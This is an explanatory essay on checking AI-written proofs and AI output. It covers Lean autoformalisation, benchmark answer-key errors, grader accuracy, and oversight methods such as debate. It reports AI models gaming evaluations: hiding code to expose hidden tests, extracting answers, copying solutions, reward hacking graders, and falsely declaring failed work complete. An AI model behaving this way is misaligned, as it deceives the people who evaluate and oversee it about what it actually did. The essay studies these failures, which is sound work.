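Someone who checks a prose proof has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before, fill in whatever the writer left out, and notice if a cited theorem doesn't quite apply. This is slow even when the writing is good. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague tried to read the paper, and said that if he had received it as a journal editor it would have gone straight into the bin. If each manuscript took a specialist one working week to check, one person would need nearly fourteen years to check all 722.

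First Proof is the best-known test of whether AI-written proofs satisfy expert readers. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but never published the proofs, which they kept encrypted for about a week, so an AI system could not have found them online. The judges also already knew one correct solution to each question.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof questions. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". The company at first thought six of its proofs were probably correct, but changed its mind about one after reading comments by the people who wrote the questions and others. Google DeepMind also counted six successes for its system Aletheia, based on the majority view of the experts it consulted, who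 disagreed about one of the six. Ten questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but for each company, one of the six proofs it favoured turned out to be wrong or disputed.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on a larger sample of easier problems, with more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly for competition problems. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed about 90 per cent of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 0.1 then gives an e of about 5 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because two judges who miss the same error agree with each other. The judges also have a large advantage over anyone reading an October manuscript, because competition problems have short solutions that they can look up.

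A model can grade proofs much faster than a person, but its verdicts need checking too. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human experts marked several models' answers to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. When two models marked the same answers, they gave up to twenty times as many points as the experts had, often for unjustified steps. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's error rates are probably much lower. But a grader's record on olympiad problems is weak evidence of how well it will grade a long research paper. The ACS article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". We can't judge how much weight to give that verdict without knowing how often GPT-5.6 Sol rejects correct research proofs.

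### Translating prose into Lean

*Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language such as Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two different tasks that go by this name. In the easier one, the theorem is already stated correctly in Lean, and the AI system uses the prose as a guide while it looks for a proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the system has to translate the definitions, statements and reasoning without changing their meaning.

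An AI system that proves a theorem in Lean without following the argument it was given can hide an error in that argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, with a deliberately faulty proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are never negative for such x. This factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and someone who saw only that result might have believed the faulty proof.

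Nothing required the model to reproduce the mistake. It revises its Lean file until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and the procedure doesn't test whether the reasoning still matches the prose. If the reasoning in the prose is wrong, the accepted proof must use different reasoning.

When the system also has to translate the theorem into Lean, it can change its meaning. For example, the sentence "a prime number divides every number in the list" has two readings for the list 6, 10, 15. It is true if it means that each number has some prime factor, but false if it means that one prime divides all three, because 2 does not divide 15, 3 does not divide 10, and 5 does not divide 6. Both readings compile in Lean, but only the first has a proof, so a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts a proof will prove the first.

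Such mistakes are common even in carefully prepared collections. The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 competition problems, each in prose and in a formal version. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of the problems. They then had AI systems translate each problem from prose and prove the result, and gave credit only if the proved theorem matched the prose. The best combination of systems succeeded on about 36 per cent of the problems. Earlier work had reported success rates of 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof, which would give about 67 per cent overall if the two were independent. After they corrected the benchmark, the best score rose to 70 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from human errors in the benchmark. *ReForm* (2025), for which experts examined 859 translations,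 reports that even translations written by human experts changed the meaning in up to 38.5 per cent of cases.

Bastounis and colleagues also report a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always do this. The phrase "the smallest odd perfect number" shows how such difficulties get into ordinary language. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists, so nobody can yet tell whether the phrase refers to anything. The result is about the worst case, though, and a human translator would be just as stuck. It doesn't predict how often a translator will make mistakes on a normal paper. The measured error rates are a better guide to that.

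### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September, a month before the large release, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about ninety years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes the flow in the proof as a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI released the paper with a Lean proof, and said the Lean files formalised the paper's results.

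Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean files and found that they do not match. One of their examples is an estimate of how smooth the solution of a certain equation must be. To control a given number of derivatives of the solution, the paper uses four more derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation, while the closest theorem in the Lean files uses five more. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and does not prove the paper's estimate. The functions in this step have infinitely many derivatives, so needing one more may cause no problem later on.

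In another example, the paper and the Lean proof use different arguments to bound the effect of the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on a single quantity and relies on a theorem from the literature. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by using a fact that is easier to prove, but its bound contains a second quantity that cannot simply be removed. When asked, GPT-6 Astra identified each of these mismatches in about three minutes, though Bastounis and colleagues describe their own checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

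They conclude that the Lean proof shows the theorem to be true, but that the paper still needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is quite possible, but then Lean has checked only the proof that people cannot read.

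Little had changed by late November, the date of the latest available reports. Lean had accepted the theorem, and no error in the prose paper had become public. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay prize rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Official recognition could therefore hardly come before late 2028. OpenAI has said that it will not claim the money.

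On 20 November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Nobody outside their team had checked the result when the Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* soon afterwards.

### Comparing the theorem with the question

The tool comparator handles the mechanical part of confirming that Lean has checked the intended theorem. A person writes a short file containing only the statement and any new definitions, with the proof left blank. Comparator builds the submitted proof separately and checks that the theorem and everything in its statement match those in the short file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. These checks prevent an AI system from changing the theorem statement, even if its proof runs to millions of lines.

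The person who wrote the short file may still have stated the question wrongly, and comparator cannot detect that. New problems for Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems therefore go through a careful review before they join the benchmark, while comparator verifies the solutions automatically.

A person may have little to do when Mathlib already contains the statement, as it did for the Riemann proof. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge released the proof, a post on the Xena Project blog set out four criteria for accepting a proof in Lean. As the Lean and Mathlib communities applied them, the statement must be correct, the files must compile, they must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same exported proof, and the checkers worked on that export. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge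 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the export is inert, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also tested the statement of the theorem itself. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he checked whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the theorem's statement were subtly wrong, those proofs would probably fail.

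For another of OpenAI's claims, the hard part was checking that the formal statement expressed the problem. On 26 October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. "Exists" needs a long definition here, and five outside physicists had to judge whether the Lean version captured it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied on 10 November. They published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page prose proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

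### Time spent finding and checking

Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's own figures for that proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. These figures, together with the other dates and times on record, allow a rough comparison.

| Result | Finding the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Average October result | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | not published |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours, with roughly 10,000 AI agents | 17 hours to write and verify the Lean proof |
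| Yang–Mills existence | not published | 15 days for five physicists to approve the formal statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | about six weeks | one day to certify, with single checkers taking from 3 to 28 minutes |

The six weeks run from 6 October, when Alpöge's work began in earnest, to 16 November. The figures measure different things, since an hour of work by 10,000 agents differs from an hour of work by one person. None of them includes the time mathematicians have spent reading the prose, and nobody has recorded that time.

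The Riemann hypothesis allows a direct comparison between machine checking and human reading. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of another proof without AI help and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported in November that they were still working through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's 17 million lines in a day. Alpöge's proof shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, but Masullo's readers still have to decide whether his own argument proves it.

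### Whether to require a formal proof

One could conclude that mathematicians should accept an AI-written result only when it comes with a formal proof. AI systems now produce some arguments that are too long for anyone to finish reading, and more short ones than anyone has time to read. Hindustan Times describes Lean's checker as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless", and therefore as a good referee for a fuzzy, statistical model. The rule would also shift the work to whoever makes the claim. A company that can run 10,000 agents on a problem can usually afford to have its proof formalised, and this seems fairer than leaving hundreds of specialists to look for mistakes without pay.

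Requiring a formal proof immediately would favour results in fields that Mathlib covers well over equally good results in other fields. Problems for Lean's leaderboard should be ones that people can state mostly with definitions already in Mathlib, plus perhaps a page of additional ones. In areas where Mathlib has little, such as Yang–Mills theory, someone would first have to write the definitions and experts would have to read them.

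Others object that a formal proof leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a result, such as whether it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Valid formal proofs of all ten results would not have revealed this.

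A formal proof also does not explain its ideas to people who want to use them. Alpöge said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since posted a draft that explains the methods to colleagues. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has done much to promote Lean, said in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

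These objections show that a formal proof is not enough, but a journal could still reasonably ask for one before it sends an AI-written paper to referees, at least in fields where the necessary definitions have been formalized. The referees would still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the result is new, and whether the paper explains the proof that Lean checked.

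Under such a rule, OpenAI could have submitted fewer than half of its main results in October. The rule might have excluded the paper with the wrong sign, because Lean would have rejected its argument as written. But the system translating the paper into Lean might have worked around the mistake, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty factorisation, leaving the wrong sign in a paper with a valid Lean proof attached.

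## Tests, answer keys and model graders for AI output

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that the usual advice about testing programs assumed a tester could tell whether each output was right, although people often write a program because they don't know the answer. She suggested some partial remedies. A tester can run the program on simple cases with known answers, compare it with a second program that someone else has written, or at least reject plainly absurd results. Rejecting absurd results would catch a program that values a large pension fund at £300, but probably not one that gives £412 million when the true figure is £418 million.

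When people ask a language model for a diagnosis, a summary or a repair to a program, the reply seldom comes with a certificate or a formal proof. Developers usually score such output with a *grader*, which is a test suite, an answer key or another AI model. Graders are sometimes wrong too. Software testers use the word "oracle" for a means of deciding whether an output is right, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* stresses that an oracle only helps with that decision and sometimes points to the wrong one.

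### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that a fraction p of a system's answers are right, and that a grader accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. An accepted answer is then right with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Take a grader with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, and a system that gets one problem in ten right. Out of 10,000 answers, 1,000 are right and the grader accepts 950 of them. It also accepts 450 of the 9,000 wrong ones. So 950 of the 1,400 accepted answers are right, or 68 per cent. The result depends heavily on how hard the problems are:

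| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but on the hardest problems the system produces so many wrong answers that the few the grader accepts outnumber the right ones. Retrying until the grader accepts an answer doesn't help, because in the last row the first accepted answer will still be wrong 84 per cent of the time.

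Reducing b helps much more than raising a. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, which is 19 for this grader. A stricter grader that accepted only half of the right answers, but just one wrong answer in 200, would multiply the odds by 100. With the stricter grader, an accepted answer in the last row would be right half the time.

Different kinds of grader tend to make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of graders used to train language models. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Test suites often accept wrong programs because they test too little. Model graders also tend to be too generous, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) likewise notes.

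Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a standard set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based program rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. If one answer in ten were right, an answer accepted by that language model would have only a 22 per cent chance of being right. But rule-based programs have bugs too. One accepted any answer that was off by one if the correct number was 10,000 or more.

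The formula treats a and b as fixed, but they can change with the system and the problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a model grader, working without an answer key, that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weaker system but only 17 per cent from a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger system's mistakes were more convincing. A stronger system also gets fewer answers wrong, which makes up for some of the grader's failure to catch them. The grader rejected 49 per cent of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6 per cent of right answers to the easiest quarter.

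### Errors in the answer keys

An answer key can be wrong as well. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, estimated at its release that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) assumed a rate of 10 per cent to be cautious. In a new version released in June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the list of changes in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, so 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent, had errors.

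The 2025 article reported that models had solved 57 per cent of the problems at least once, and guessed that unlimited further attempts would raise this to no more than 70 per cent. It attributed another 10 per cent to faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20 per cent were probably beyond the models of the time. That last figure now looks doubtful, because when the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit and the problem looks harder than it is.

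The best-known tests of programming have similar faults. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a bug in an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

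In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description left out. In one case, the original developers had fixed three faults at once, but the model was told about only one.

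OpenAI audited the problems where faults were most likely, so the figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to those problems. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of all 500, and there may be others among the 362 that nobody audited. If no one could pass those 82 honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent. Three experts had reviewed each problem in 2024 to remove faults of this kind, but they missed many.

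GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the official fixes or problem descriptions from memory. A model can therefore pass a faulty test because it has already seen the answer.

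OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An informal audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

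The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. With 30 per cent of the tasks broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could have scored at most 70 per cent, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests were so lax that they would have accepted incomplete repairs. Models may also have guessed or found out what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another company, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

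### How to score a model that cheats

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. To estimate the time horizon, METR gives the model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results.

In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) scored the results in three ways:

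| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates are so far apart partly because they depend on very few tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. In an invented example, a model honestly completes two of the five, cheats on two and fails one. Its success rate on the longest tasks would be 40 per cent if cheating counted as failure, 80 per cent if it counted as success, and 67 per cent if METR left those attempts out. The rate falls below half within the range METR tested only if cheating counts as failure. Otherwise, METR would have to extend the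 curve to lengths for which it has no tasks to find where the rate falls below half.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That measures what the model did within the rules, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives it credit for work it didn't do. The choice of method depends on what one wants to know, so a better grader wouldn't settle it. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success under all three methods.

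METR considered none of the estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Training against an imperfect grader

Companies also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. So a grader's mistake can change how the model behaves.

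If the mistakes are random, training can tolerate a surprising number of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified model of this kind of training. If w is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes over time at the rate

−η(a − b)w²(1 − w)²/σ,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ measures how much the grader's scores vary. When a is greater than b, w falls and the model improves. When they are equal, the grader's verdicts carry no information and there is no systematic change. When b is greater, the model gets worse. The rate is also zero when w is 1, because a model that never gives a right answer gives the training nothing to reinforce.

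A grader can be useful for training even if no one should rely on any single grade. Suppose it accepts 60 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If one answer in ten is right, an accepted answer has only an 18 per cent chance of being right. But right answers still score higher on average, and training averages over thousands of answers.

Experiments partly support this analysis. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose when a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average score in a programming experiment was 0.892 when the grader made each kind of error 5 per cent of the time, and 0.869 when it did so 30 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, where the grader's verdicts are random, the score was 0.781, presumably close to what the model could do before training.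 Nearly all of these scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

Some models tolerate wrong verdicts in training better than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained with 40 per cent of the verdicts reversed scored 72.02 per cent, almost as high as the 75.85 per cent it scored with correct verdicts. Another model collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, although a − b was still 0.4.

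Grading errors that the model can learn to trigger do much more damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of right answers fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. In another, a language model used as the grader tended to accept answers whose opening words seemed to introduce an explanation of the reasoning. After training, 94 per cent of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a third grader, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into producing nothing, because the grader sometimes accepted empty answers.

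Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A grader's error rate on ordinary answers poorly predicts whether it will happen, since those answers may almost never contain the trigger. Once a model produces the trigger by chance and gets a high score, training makes the trigger more common, and b can rise from nearly zero to nearly one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs at the start.

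### Models that grade and criticise

A language model can grade work that has no answer key, and it can do so thousands of times an hour. The simplest method is to ask it whether an answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that some models have accepted a reply that was only a colon. In one study, Llama-3-70B accepted meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6 per cent of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but larger models in that study were not consistently better at rejecting such replies.

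Asking a model whether its own work is finished is even less useful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an analysis of ten models used as programming agents, in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5 per cent) ended with a message that the work was complete. If half of all runs succeeded and every successful run ended with such a message, seeing the message would raise the estimated chance that a run had succeeded only from 50 to 57 per cent.

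A panel of different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because models learn from similar texts and tend to make the same mistakes. If two graders as good as the first example made independent errors, and both accepted an answer to one of the hardest problems, the chance that it was correct would rise from 16 per cent to 78 per cent. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used together as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and two colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Separately written programs have the same problem of common-cause error, which can affect a solver and its grader as easily as two graders.

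It may be better to have a model point out specific errors for someone else to confirm. OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries in 2022 and computer code in 2024, and people who saw the criticisms found faults they would otherwise have missed. A criticism works somewhat like a certificate, because a reader can check a claim that line 40 divides by zero without reviewing the whole program. The models also reported faults that weren't there, which a reader can usually dismiss, but when a model reports no faults the reader has nothing to check.

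In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, several agents independently examined each flagged task. They could run the tests, inspect the project's files and study earlier attempts. The agents confirmed 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that were too lax. Engineers most often chose this as the problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. Agents may have missed some of these because a missing test, unlike a test that rejects a good repair, produces no failure to investigate.

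### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. The judge only has to decide which system won, without solving the problem. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

Suppose, for example, one debater claims a thousand numbers add up to 50,210, and the other says the total is wrong. The first debater must give totals for the two halves of the list, and the judge checks that they add up to 50,210. If 50,210 is wrong, at least one of the two totals is wrong, and the second debater points out a wrong one. The first then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up. The judge has checked ten small additions and one number instead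 of adding a thousand.

Most arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater may be able to split a false claim into many plausible steps, so that the honest one knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one debater breaks up the claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, but only if small changes in those probabilities don't affect the argument's conclusion too much.

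In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about long stories that the judges had not read. Debate raised the share of right answers from 60 to 88 per cent for human judges and from 48 to 76 per cent for model judges. The debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine, which isn't possible in many real disputes. In a larger study the same year, Google DeepMind found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. When judges already had all the information, they were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when answering alone.

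How well debate works also depends on how much weaker the judge is than the system it oversees. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten times as often as the opponent. They estimated that a judge 400 points weaker than the system would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate. In a game where the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code, the figure was 10 per cent. These estimates come from curves fitted to simple games, so they are a poor guide to how often real oversight would fail, but they suggest that oversight gets much harder as the gap grows.

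### Training a solver to write checkable answers

Researchers can train the solver to write answers that a weaker grader can easily check, instead of improving the grader. A group at the University of Toronto and elsewhere called this a *prover–verifier game* in 2021. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried it on school mathematics problems, with a large model as the solver and a much smaller one as the grader.

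Researchers trained a solver to play two roles. They rewarded it for right answers that convinced a verifier in the "helpful" role, and for wrong answers that convinced the verifier in the "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of answer, so that it learned to recognise the latest tricks, and repeated the cycle. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check.

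Rewarding the solver only for right answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. But training for checkable answers improved accuracy only about half as much. It also requires an answer key during training to tell the helpful answers from the sneaky ones, and no key exists for the work that most needs checking.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took a related approach in 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, which wrote proofs that a trained grader scored. The grader had to list the faults in each proof and give a mark. At first DeepSeek rewarded it for giving the right mark, so it could earn full reward while inventing the faults. DeepSeek then added a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real, and by that grader's scores the quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But any errors the second grader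 made would also affect this measurement. In the last rounds of training, graders supplied all the new marks without human help, which saved experts much work but made it less likely that anyone would notice an error the graders shared.

### Research that has no answer key

Nobody can write an answer key for a research question that is still open. *Into the Unknown* (2026) instead had a scientist propose a research direction and list conditions that a good paper on it must satisfy. AI agents then did the research and wrote papers that looked like real research papers, but none met the scientist's standard. Such a list is better for exposing bad work than for recognising good work, because a paper might satisfy every condition and still be wrong in a way the scientist hadn't foreseen.

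Another option is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them, but this is a weak test. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer could also submit many papers and mention only the ones that got in. If reviewers accepted one bad paper in twenty, a developer who submitted fifty bad papers could expect two or three acceptances.

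In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike what it was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

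The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done the engineering without human help, except with one software bug. They started with sensible ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, unconvincing experiments. One agent tried a few methods that failed and concluded that none could work, which the reviewer called a "'proof by example' fallacy". Kirgis and colleagues repeated that project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures.

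The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the authors later raised. But its criticism was milder than theirs and listed the worst faults among many minor ones, so the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

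Kirgis and colleagues point out that these results can't establish that AI reviewers can already recognise bad research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A fairer test would mix such papers with good ones, perhaps including Kirgis and colleagues' own, and count both the bad papers accepted and the good papers rejected.

The human verdicts have limits too. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. Two papers are a very small sample, but the method is hard to expand because each review took an expert days. The reviewers could judge the work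 so well because they had already spent months on the same question, and there would have been no such experts if the agents had chosen a question that nobody had studied.
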